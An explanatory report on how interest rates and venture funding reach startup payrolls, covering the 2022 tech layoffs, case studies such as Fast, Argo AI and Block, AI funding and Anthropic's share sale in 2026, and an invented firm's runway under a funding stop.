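
Interest rates affect startups more than most companies because investors expect their profits many years from now. Before any allowance for risk, a startup that will be worth $100m in ten years is worth about $95m today if safe government debt pays 0.51% a year, but less than $60m if it pays 5.33%. Venture investors want a far higher return than government debt offers, but a rise in the safe rate still makes distant profits less attractive to them.

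Low rates also brought hedge funds, sovereign wealth funds and large companies into the venture market in search of better returns. The value of venture deals they took part in rose by 157% between 2019 and 2021, according to Carta's *Investors pulled back from late-stage VC in 2023*. Higher valuations made hiring cheaper for founders, and many took on staff well before their sales could cover the wages.

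Some of the demand behind the hiring was real. Roger Lee, who runs the layoff tracker Layoffs.fyi, told Helhoski and VanderKnyff (2026), in *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs*, that people worked, shopped and socialised online during the pandemic and tech companies hired to serve them. In early 2022, the extra demand began to fall and money became more expensive.

The US figures in this table come from the *Q2 2026 PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor*. The last column shows Layoffs.fyi's worldwide counts, as news outlets have reported them.

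| Year | US venture investment | US venture deals | Tech layoffs counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $176.1bn | 14,221 | over 70,000 (from March) |
| 2021 | $358.6bn | 19,699 | about 15,000 |
| 2022 | $236.6bn | 18,303 | 165,269 |
| 2023 | $166.2bn | 15,475 | about 262,000 |
| 2024 | $215.2bn | 15,407 | 152,922 |
| 2025 | $319.2bn | 16,348 | 122,549 |

Startups worldwide raised $681 billion in 2021 and $445 billion in 2022, according to Tech Brew's *2022 saw a historic decline in VC funding* (2023). They raised $285 billion in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Startups suffer challenging year as funding plummets 38% in 2023* (2024).

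Investors also got much less money back. The total value of sales and stock market listings of American venture-backed companies fell from $753.2 billion in 2021 to $71.4 billion in 2022, according to NVCA's *Exit activity and late-stage dealmaking decline*. A startup that had planned to raise its next round in late 2022 therefore faced investors who had less cash coming in and could earn a decent return elsewhere without risk.

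### What the layoff counts include

Startups made most of the cuts at first. Tech companies laid off fewer than 10,000 people in the first quarter of 2022, and the pace picked up sharply in May, according to *There's only one time tech layoffs have ever happened faster* (Morris, 2023). In July, Axios' *Sign of the times* (2022) reported that the layoffs were still mostly in financial technology, lending, crypto and property, which higher interest rates hurt most directly.

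From November 2022, large listed companies made many of the cuts. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce accounted for nearly half of the 147,000 tech layoffs between October 2022 and January 2023, according to fDi Intelligence. These companies didn't need new capital to pay their staff, but cut jobs because their share prices, sales and profits had suffered. The 262,000 layoffs counted in 2023 are therefore a poor measure of how many jobs startups lost.

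Layoffs.fyi also misses some layoffs. It includes only those that a company has announced, the media have reported or someone has otherwise verified, and it describes its own figures as a likely undercount. It may miss a ten-person startup that closes quietly but not cuts at Meta, so it probably overstates large companies' share of layoffs. It also excludes people who quit and weren't replaced. Another tracker, TrueUp, counted about 246,000 tech layoffs in 2025, twice as many as Layoffs.fyi, according to CFO Brew (2026). Totals can also change after a year ends. Morris gave 153,160 for 2022 just after that year ended, but by August 2026 the figure was 165,269, according to *2026 Tech Layoffs Already Exceed the 2025 Total* (Semjonova, 2026).

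Many of the large companies had hired far more people than they cut. Meta's first round of layoffs, in November 2022, cut 11,000 jobs, about a quarter of the 41,540 it had added since 2019. fDi calculates that the ten companies with the biggest cuts had added about 875,000 staff since 2019 and dismissed roughly 90,000. But Amazon added 743,000 of those staff, many of them in warehouses, so the comparison makes the office layoffs look smaller than they were.

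### Fast: 450 staff and $600,000 of sales

Fast, a San Francisco startup founded in 2019, made a button that let shoppers pay on other companies' websites with one click. Early in 2021 it raised $102 million in a round led by the payments company Stripe, according to NPR's *Fast, the easy checkout startup, shuts down after burning through investors' money* (2022). This brought its total funding to about $124 million. The newsletter writer Labuz reported that its staff grew from 90 in 2020 to around 400 in 2021.

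Fast's product brought in $600,000 in 2021, according to The Information, or about $1,500 per employee. By the end of the year the company was burning $10 million a month, so a whole year's sales would have covered less than two days. Fast handled about 100,000 orders in all of 2021. Labuz estimates that it needed 1.5 to 1.8 million a month to break even, about 200 times its monthly average that year.

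In February 2022 Fast's head of engineering told Business Insider that the company would double its headcount of 390 by the end of the year. Fast was also trying to raise money at a valuation above $1 billion. When investors refused, it halved the valuation and offered to lay off about half its staff, according to Axios (2022). By the end it was asking for $100 million at a valuation of $450 million, only 10% below its previous one, The Information reported.

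Fast's costs help to explain why nobody accepted. Payroll made up more than 60% of its operating costs, so halving the staff would have reduced the burn from $10 million a month to about $7 million. The new $100 million would then have lasted about 14 months, and Fast would have had to find nearly all of its customers in that time. A year earlier, investors might have provided the money in the hope that others would fund the company after it ran out.

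Fast closed on 5 April 2022, and about 450 people lost their jobs. According to The Information, many had "no inkling" of the trouble until a few days before. Premature hiring did more damage than marketing, as payroll made up more than 60% of costs, but press reports emphasized Fast's spending on publicity, including a $1 million offer to the pop duo the Chainsmokers.

Fast's engineers did better than their colleagues, as the lender Affirm said it would offer jobs to the "vast majority" of them. Affirm paid $10 million and forgave a $15 million loan in return for the right to hire Fast's employees and an option to buy its assets, according to the deal database VectorShift.

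Fast's rival Bolt shrank instead of closing. Fortune (2022) reported that Bolt dismissed about 250 people, a third of its staff, in May 2022 to make its cash last longer, only months after investors had valued it at $11 billion. Bolt made its cuts while it could still pay its remaining staff, whereas Fast offered to cut staff only when it needed a new investor to survive.

### Argo AI: 2,000 staff and two main backers

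Argo AI developed self-driving systems for cars and had almost no sales. Ford and Volkswagen each owned 39% of it. Its workforce passed 1,000 in June 2020, when it took over Volkswagen's self-driving unit, according to Fortune (2020). By 2022 it had about 2,000 employees. SiliconANGLE's *Ford- and VW-backed self-driving car startup Argo AI shutting down* (2022) reported that Argo had raised $3.6 billion. That is about $1.8 million per employee.

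Argo laid off 150 people in July 2022 and announced on 26 October that it was closing. That day, Ford reported a $2.7 billion write-down of its investment in Argo and a net loss of $827 million for the quarter, according to Quartz (2022). Ford had decided to put its money into driver assistance, which it could sell sooner. Its technology chief, Doug Field, said building a robotaxi for busy cities was "harder than putting a man on the moon", according to Fortune (2022).

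Ford's reason was technical, but the economy mattered too. Amazon nearly rescued Argo but withdrew from the talks as the economy weakened and it began cutting costs, according to Air Freight News. Ford was probably right that robotaxis would need a lot more money. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had raised $27.1 billion by mid-2026, more than seven times Argo's total, though investors then valued it at $126 billion. In 2022, Ford would have had to fund years of losses while returns on safe investments were rising every month.

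Only some of Argo's staff can be traced to new jobs.

- **Ford** set up a subsidiary, Latitude AI, in March 2023 to work on hands-free motorway driving. It has about 550 employees, and WESA (2023), a Pittsburgh radio station, reported that Ford was hiring them from Argo. That is a little over a quarter of Argo's workforce.
- **Volkswagen** also made offers, but none of these reports says how many people accepted.
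- **Stack AV**, a driverless truck company started by Argo's founders, had 150 staff by September 2023, according to Fortune (2023), though some of them may have come from elsewhere. The Japanese investor SoftBank reportedly put in more than $1 billion.

Even if all 150 people at Stack AV came from Argo, about 1,300 Argo employees, or 65%, must have joined Volkswagen, found work elsewhere or become unemployed. All Argo employees received severance packages with insurance and bonuses. Those whom neither carmaker hired also received termination pay, so they left on better terms than most employees of startups that run out of cash.

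Argo's closure shows a weakness in using runway to judge job security. Its two main owners could afford to keep funding it, but they decided the product was too far off. An AI startup that depends on one or two large companies for money, instead of on customers, runs the same risk.

### Faster than the dot-com bust, but shallower

Global funding fell 35% in 2022, a steeper drop than the one after the dot-com bubble, according to Tech Brew, which cited the data company Preqin. Layoffs also came sooner than they did after that bubble. The Nasdaq peaked in November 2021, and layoffs over the next two years were heaviest in January 2023. By autumn 2023, Layoffs.fyi had counted 75,912 layoffs for January, according to AltIndex's *Tech Companies Laid Off 226,000 Employees YTD* (2023).

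| | After the 2000 peak | After the 2021 peak |
|---|---|---|
| Startups or deals funded | down about 90% (internet startups, per quarter) | down 21% (all US deals, per year) |
| Time from share-price peak to heaviest job losses | about 15 to 27 months | about 14 months |
| Jobs | Silicon Valley high-tech employment down 26% by 2004 | about 427,000 layoffs worldwide in two years |

The rows on funding and jobs are not exact comparisons. The dot-com funding figure covers only the sector that collapsed, while the recent one covers all startups, including the AI companies that received a third of the money in 2023. Silicon Valley's 26% is a net loss of jobs, but Layoffs.fyi counts layoffs without subtracting people who found new jobs. Morris cites a survey by the job site ZipRecruiter in which 79% of laid-off tech workers had a new job within three months.

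Morris nonetheless calls the dot-com layoffs far worse, because two million people lost their jobs in 2001. That number must include many jobs outside technology, since Silicon Valley's high-tech industries employed only about 544,000 people at their peak.

The fall was shallower partly because venture funds still had money. They had raised $485 billion between 2020 and 2022, according to NVCA's *2026 Yearbook* (2026), so they could keep supporting companies they had already backed. After 2000, by contrast, new commitments to internet funds almost stopped. The largest tech companies were also profitable in 2022, so they could hire people startups had laid off, at least until they started cutting jobs themselves.

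Companies adjusted mainly by not hiring, which does not show up in layoff counts. Lisa Simon, chief economist at Revelio Labs, told OPB (2026) that monthly layoffs had averaged about 2,000 between 2015 and 2019 and were now around 6,000, but that the lack of hiring was the bigger change. Startups can shrink quickly this way because many people leave anyway. Bai found that about 41% of people who join a startup leave within two years. If a 100-person company lost staff at that rate and replaced nobody, it would have about 77 people after a year without any layoffs. Carta's startups have hired far fewer people since hiring peaked in January 2022.

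Other startups accepted a down round, raising money at a lower valuation than before. Down rounds made up 25% of the deals that the law firm Cooley handled in the last quarter of 2023, one of the highest shares since its records began in 2012, according to Pilot's *VC Market Update*. A down round can save jobs by providing cash for payroll, but employees' share options may become worthless. Late-stage valuations dropped to a six-year low in 2023, while those for the youngest companies reached a record high.

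Closures are the hardest to measure. PitchBook and NVCA thought that shutdowns and bankruptcies had probably increased in 2023, but more than 4,000 American companies also raised their first venture money that year. Some of the damage came later. Nearly half of the venture investors active in 2021 have since left the market, so a startup from that boom may have no original backer to ask for help.

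### Block's 40% cut in 2026

Companies were still cutting jobs in 2026, and by then many gave AI as the reason. The clearest dispute over this explanation involves Block, which owns the payments business Square and the money-transfer service Cash App. On 26 February its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, announced that it would dismiss more than 4,000 people, about 40% of its staff, leaving just under 6,000. He wrote to shareholders that "intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company", according to American Banker's *Block's AI-driven staff purge comes with a warning*. Critics replied that Block had hired too many people during the boom and was only now correcting the mistake.

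Block's case rests partly on its results. Dorsey said Block was not in trouble and its gross profit was growing (Peters, 2026, *Jack Dorsey’s Block cuts nearly half of its staff in AI gamble*). Block also raised its 2026 forecast to 18% growth in gross profit and 54% growth in profit, according to Fortune (2026). It had invested heavily in AI tools, including its own, Goose. A company that has simply hired too many people usually doesn't cut this deeply until business is bad.

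The evidence for delayed correction is mostly about timing. Block had been restructuring since 2024, with repeated job cuts, because its shares had lagged, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026). Less than three weeks before Block announced that it would cut nearly half its staff, *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) had reported a much smaller cut. AI tools can't have improved enough in three weeks to explain the difference, though Dorsey may already have been planning the larger cut. Fortune (2026) reported that Block also dismissed someone it had hired only weeks earlier to work on AI, which suggests that managers settled on the size of the cut late.

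Block also had a reason to prefer the AI explanation. Its shares rose more than 20% before the market opened the next day (Kurtenbach, 2026, *Jack Dorsey lays off 40% of Block*). Investors might have welcomed a large saving whatever the reason, but a company that is ahead in using AI sounds better than one that hired badly. Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) describes suspicions that companies use AI as an excuse for ordinary cost-cutting.

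Block's profit forecast would look much the same if AI had replaced the staff, if they had never been necessary, or if the company was giving up future growth. If gross profit rises by 18% while headcount falls by 40%, gross profit per employee nearly doubles. But most of the gross profit in 2026 will come from products that Block had already built, and a payments company can dismiss many of the people working on future products without losing much revenue for a year or two. Better evidence would be whether Block keeps growing in 2027 and 2028 without hiring people back.

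Both explanations are probably partly right. Block was already shrinking for ordinary reasons, and AI may have persuaded Dorsey that he could cut many more jobs. Employees can lose their jobs even when a company's revenue covers its whole payroll, as Block's 40% cut shows.

Some other cuts in 2026 fit neither explanation. According to Helhoski and VanderKnyff, Oracle laid off 30,000 people in April to help pay for AI infrastructure. If each employee cost $240,000 a year, the layoffs would save about $7 billion annually. A company can make such cuts even if AI can't do the work of the people who leave, because it wants to spend their wages on compute.

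## How a fall in funding would reach AI startups' payrolls now

Rising interest rates and falling share prices came before the layoffs of 2022, and both were back in autumn 2026. The US Federal Reserve raised rates in the third quarter for the first time in 14 months, and the government was paying 5.27% to borrow for ten years, according to *资本即产能* ("Capital is capacity"), a 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Venture funding has slowed since the spring but has not collapsed. If funding did collapse, the effect on a startup's staff would depend on how much cash the startup had, how far it could cut other costs and whether anyone wanted to buy it.

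### Where the money is going

Startups worldwide raised $159 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 25% less than in the second. AI startups raised $102 billion of that, or 64%, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026), which uses Crunchbase's startup data. The accounting firm KPMG counts more deals but also finds a 25% drop, from $227.4 billion in the second quarter (KPMG, 2026) to $170.9 billion in the third (Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter*, 2026).

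The drop came from the largest rounds. According to Crunchbase, startups raised $679 billion in the first nine months, including $159 billion in the third quarter, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic closed a giant round. That leaves about $520 billion for the first half. OpenAI and Anthropic took 43% of it, and all other startups together raised an average of about $148 billion a quarter. The rest of the market therefore probably got slightly more money in the third quarter than before.

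Most of that money still went to a small number of companies, as figures for four periods show.

| Period | Total raised | Share taken by the largest rounds |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, worldwide | $189bn | 83% to three companies |
| Second quarter, worldwide (KPMG) | $227.4bn | 46% to ten deals |
| Third quarter, worldwide (Crunchbase) | $159bn | about a third to 27 companies |
| October, United States | $20.8bn | 68% to 43 rounds |

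The February figures come from Lazarus (2026), in *February was the biggest month in venture history*, and the three companies were OpenAI, Anthropic and Waymo. AlleyWatch's *The October 2026 US Venture Capital Funding Report* (2026) found that October's total was 25% below September's but 71% above October 2025's. One large round can greatly change a monthly total, so a single low month is weak evidence of a fall in funding.

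Many startups already find it hard to raise money. *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that the number of deals fell by 23%, while AI took a record 82.7% of American deal value. It also cites Nnamdi Iregbulem's estimate that only 4% of seed-stage startups move on to the next stage each quarter, or about 15% a year at that rate. New seed rounds value startups at ten times the median for existing seed startups, so the valuations in the news apply to a small, fortunate group.

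Large companies now provide much of AI startups' funding. Huxiu puts corporate investors' share of the value of American AI venture deals at 87.9%, though this probably counts the full value of every round a corporate investor joined. Nvidia alone invested more than $40 billion in AI companies in the first four months of 2026. AI startups' chip and cloud suppliers are also among their main investors, so a bad year for those suppliers could quickly reduce startup funding.

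### Anthropic's share sale and OpenAI's unfinished round

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, raised more in a day than most venture markets do in a year. It broke the $75 billion record that SpaceX set in June. According to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026), Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November before falling to around $100.

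Anthropic's offering raised $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion and existing shareholders the rest (Anthropic, 2026). News reports give $81.3 billion because they leave out the 147 million shares the banks later sold under their option. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of shares privately to seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom. It will presumably spend some of that money on compute from these companies, which makes it circular financing.

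Anthropic has another $117.6 billion before fees. Without it, if revenue had stayed at its third-quarter level, compute contracts would have used up the company's cash by about the middle of 2029. With it, the company would reach the end of 2030 with roughly $15 billion left, after which its contracted payments fall to about $30 billion a year. If revenue dropped by a third and stayed there, the new money would make the cash last until early 2030 instead of autumn 2028. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has ordered, which would use up the cash sooner in both cases.

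OpenAI has had a much harder time raising money. In September it planned to sell $30 billion of shares at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026), which retells a Financial Times report. OpenAI then cut the target to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Some investors reduced their commitments when OpenAI set a deadline at the end of October, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026).

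Deutscher (2026) reported the first $11 billion of OpenAI's new funding on 6 November, in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. Nearly four weeks later, the total was still about $11 billion. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest.

According to Faisal, investors had two main objections. Anthropic's offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion people had first expected, which makes OpenAI's price harder to defend. OpenAI also made an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, against Anthropic's $567 million. OpenAI replied that its run rate grew by more than 70% that quarter, and it has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, triple the 2026 figure.

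OpenAI expects to burn $3.75 billion a month, a rate at which $11 billion lasts about three months. But it completed a $122 billion round in March, which would cover 32 months if all of it had arrived in cash. Its staff are therefore unlikely to miss a paycheck soon. Two investors said OpenAI may have to go public at less than $1.25 trillion, so any shares its staff hold could still lose value.

### How much of Nvidia's fall was about AI

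Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost nearly half its market value, about $2.7 trillion, in six weeks. *2,7 Billionen Dollar futsch* (2026) ("$2.7 trillion gone"), a German report, attributes this to the affair surrounding Jensen Huang, by then no longer Nvidia's chief executive. The dates support only part of that explanation. We can divide the loss into three periods using the percentage falls in IANS's *Nvidia loses $1.57 trillion in market value amid AI growth fears* (2026).

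| Period | Value at the end | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| From the peak to about 2 November | $5.0tn | $0.9tn |
| Week to 9 November | $4.3tn | $0.7tn |
| After 9 November | about $3.2tn | about $1.1tn |

A third of the loss came in the first period, before Huang's public statement. AI shares fell most sharply in that period on Friday 30 October, after several large technology companies announced lower spending on data centres and chips than analysts had forecast. Those companies are Nvidia's biggest customers, so their announcements were a direct reason to doubt AI demand.

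On Sunday 8 November Huang acknowledged an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore that had bought nearly $2 billion of Nvidia's chips. Reporters had been asking whether chips had reached China in breach of American export rules. President Trump said the next day that the FBI was looking into the relationship, and Nvidia's board began its own investigation.

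The largest loss came after that. In the same weeks, investors paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had first asked, which they would have been unlikely to do if they were giving up on AI generally. Most of the later fall was therefore probably specific to Nvidia. Investors still had doubts about AI, though. According to Constantin, AI shares fell again on 3 December after a report of OpenAI's revenue shortfall.

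Lenders look more worried than shareholders. CoreWeave borrows to build AI data centres and rents them out. Dominguez, citing the newsletter Newcomer, reports that its bonds yield 15%, while its plans depend on rates closer to 6%. On $10 billion of debt, the difference is $900 million a year in interest. A similar company, Firmus, withdrew its planned share sale. Jobs at such companies depend on borrowing as well as venture capital, so they could disappear while startups were still raising money.

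### The invented firm when funding stops

With 100 staff, the invented firm has $24m in cash and 11 months of runway. Suppose investors stop funding companies like it. Some of its customers are startups that are also short of money, so its sales fall by 30%, from $0.6m a month to $0.42m. Its compute bill is fixed by contract. Its net burn rises from $2.2m a month to $2.38m, and its runway falls to ten months.

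The firm loses only one month of runway, but it was counting on a new round before the cash ran out. Now the founders want the money to last 24 months, about as long as American venture investment took to fall from its 2021 peak to its 2023 low. That limits the burn to $1.0m a month. With $0.42m from customers, the firm can spend $1.42m a month. Compute and other costs take $0.8m, and the remaining $0.62m pays 31 people, so 69 lose their jobs.

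| What happens | Staff the firm can keep for 24 months |
|---|---|
| Funding stops, sales hold at $0.6m | 40 |
| Sales also fall 30%, compute bill fixed | 31 |
| Sales fall 30%, compute bill falls 30% | 38 |
| Compute fixed, 69 or more dismissed with two months' pay each | 24 |
| Compute fixed, founders wait three months before cutting | 21 |
| Compute fixed, founders wait six months before cutting | 8 |

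The end of funding accounts for 60 of the 69 job losses, and the fall in sales for the other nine, because customers were covering so little of the firm's costs. At a company whose customers already covered the payroll, the fall in sales would account for most of the losses, and their number would depend on how many customers left.

A company with fixed compute costs would keep seven fewer staff than one that could cut its compute spending. An application company that pays for models by use would probably end up closer to 38 staff, since its bill falls when customers ask for less. A model developer with long contracts would be closer to 31. A company that hired staff by relying on free or discounted compute from an investor could be worse off than either if the discount ended.

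Delaying layoffs does far more damage. Every month at 100 staff costs $2.38m, more than twice what the firm can afford, and after six months it can keep only eight people. They would have to run the product, answer customers and find new ones, so in practice the firm would close or sell itself. Even the figure of 31 holds only if customers stay after most of the people who served them have gone.

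Founders have got used to raising money quickly, which may tempt them to put off job cuts if funding falls. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026) ("We studied 914 AI companies and rethought bubbles") found that the median gap between an AI company's funding rounds was 15 months in 2021 and seven months in 2026. The figure covers only companies that did raise again, so it makes another round look more certain than it is.

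Funding for a particular kind of AI can fall sharply even in a good market. The same study, by the Chinese research outlet Beating, grouped funding by technology and year and found that it more than halved in 14 of 84 cases. Funding for tools that automate office work fell from $5.1 billion in 2021 to under $0.7 billion a year over the next two years, while global private investment in AI fell by only 28% from 2021 to 2023. Funding for their own company's product is therefore more useful for employees to watch than the totals for AI.

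### Three companies that cut or closed

Character.AI, Builder.ai and Scale AI had all raised large sums, and each got into trouble for a different reason.

**Character.AI** ran a service for chatting with invented characters. In August 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license its technology and rehire its co-founder, Noam Shazeer. About 30 of its roughly 130 employees also went to Google. The remaining company faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, Futurism reported when the company announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Disney offered $20 million for it, according to the Beating study.

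Character.AI announced that a buyer won the platform at auction in early December with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. That is about 1% of what Google had paid two years earlier. The service is to continue, but a buyer doesn't have to keep everyone who worked on it.

Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted app development, had raised about $450 million from investors including Microsoft. It began insolvency proceedings in May 2025, after a lender took $37 million from its accounts and left it unable to pay most of its staff. According to press reports at the time, it had cut its 2024 sales figure from $220 million to about $55 million. Anyone relying on the first figure would have overestimated fourfold how many jobs its customers were supporting. Debt also made the collapse much faster, because a lender can sometimes seize cash at once, while a venture investor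 can only refuse to provide more.

**Scale AI**, which prepares the data that developers use to train models, had revenue of about $870 million in 2024. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of it and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. A month later Scale dismissed 200 employees, about 14% of its staff, and ended its work with 500 contractors. Its new chief executive, Jason Droege, told staff that it had expanded its generative-AI business too quickly. But some of Scale's largest customers, including Google, had also begun to move their work elsewhere because they competed with Meta.

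### Who gains when a larger company takes the team

A startup that can't raise money may still find a buyer. Dina (2026), in *AI startups drive Europe’s best funding quarter in four years*, reports that AI startups had bought 195 other startups in 2026 by early October. The finance chief of Legora, a Swedish maker of AI tools for lawyers, called acquisitions "explicitly part of how we accelerate what we’re building". But these buyers also depend largely on venture capital, so many would stop buying just when sellers most needed them. Profitable technology companies are more dependable buyers.

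In the Beating study, most AI companies that have reached an end since the 1980s were absorbed by others, with the share between 60% and 83% in every period. Among makers of generative-AI applications it was 19 out of 21, but that sample is small and comes from boom years. The shares for computer vision and self-driving companies, 56% and 64%, are probably a better guide to a bad market because their funding has already collapsed once. The study drew its companies from industry rankings, stock exchange lists and similar records, so it will have missed small startups that closed quietly.

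Since 2024 the largest buyers have often paid for a non-exclusive licence to a startup's technology and hired its founders and main engineers, instead of buying the company. The company carries on without them, and the arrangement avoids a merger review. The Beating study lists several of these deals.

| Buyer | Startup | Date | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Inflection | March 2024 | about $650m |
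| Google | Character.AI | August 2024 | about $2.7bn |
| Google | Windsurf | 2025 | $2.4bn |
| Nvidia | Enfabrica, Groq and Poolside | September 2025 to August 2026 | about $26.9bn |

Suppose a larger company pays the invented firm $60m for a licence and hires its 20 best engineers. If investors put in $60m and have the right to get their money back first, they take the whole fee. The 20 engineers have new jobs, probably with higher pay. The other 80 employees stay at a firm with $24m in the bank and a lower payroll, so its runway rises from 11 months to 13. But the firm has lost the people who could improve the product, and new investors will want to know why they left.

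According to the Beating study, the fee usually repays investors first, while the remaining staff and the latest investors bear more of the risk. The number of employees who benefit varies widely between deals. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff. At Scale, Meta's money went to shareholders, including employees with vested shares (shares they had worked long enough to keep).

When a larger company hires a startup's leaders, the position of the remaining employees can change quickly, as it did at Windsurf, a maker of coding tools. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers in July 2025, leaving about 250 people behind. Three days later, Cognition bought the rest of the company and promised that every employee would share in the proceeds. Within about three weeks, Cognition had dismissed 30 of them and offered buyouts to the other 200 or so, The Information reported.

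Moving to the larger company doesn't guarantee a secure job either. Meta cut about 600 jobs at the superintelligence lab Wang had gone to run, four months after setting it up.

### Which companies' staff are most exposed

This ranking runs from most to least exposed. Exposure means the chance that a given employee would lose their job within two years of a sharp fall in funding, not the number of jobs at stake.

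| Kind of company | Why its staff are exposed | What protects them |
|---|---|---|
| Application companies with thin margins that sell to other startups | Their sales and their funding would fall together, and each sale brings in little to pay wages | A buyer, or cheaper models |
| Seed-stage startups that haven't raised money recently | Very few move on to the next stage even now | Small teams that can live on modest sales |
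| Smaller model developers | Compute is hard to cut, and payroll is a large enough cost to be worth cutting | Business customers, or a licence-and-hire deal |
| Data-centre companies that borrow | High interest rates and lower spending by technology companies | Long contracts with customers who can pay |
| OpenAI | It expects to spend about 2.3 times its revenue in 2026 | A very large March round and fast-growing sales |
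| Research labs with large rounds and few staff | They have little or no revenue, and a few backers could lose patience | Enough cash to pay staff for years |
| Application companies with healthy margins and ordinary business customers | A recession would reduce their sales | Customers pay for much of the payroll |
| Anthropic | Usage-based sales could fall while compute payments continue | Cash from operations and about $250bn in reserve |

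The middle of the ranking is the least certain. OpenAI's position would improve quickly if it came close to its revenue forecast for 2027, and a research lab could look safe until its backers changed their minds, as Ford and Volkswagen did with Argo AI. The lab's researchers would also find new jobs more easily than its salespeople or customer-support workers, because larger companies are already paying billions to hire researchers.

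The ranking would also depend on why funding fell. Higher interest rates would hurt seed-stage startups and data-centre companies first. If businesses instead decided that AI wasn't worth what they were paying, the companies with the most customers would be hurt first, and even Anthropic's staff would be affected before the staff of a lab that had never sold anything.
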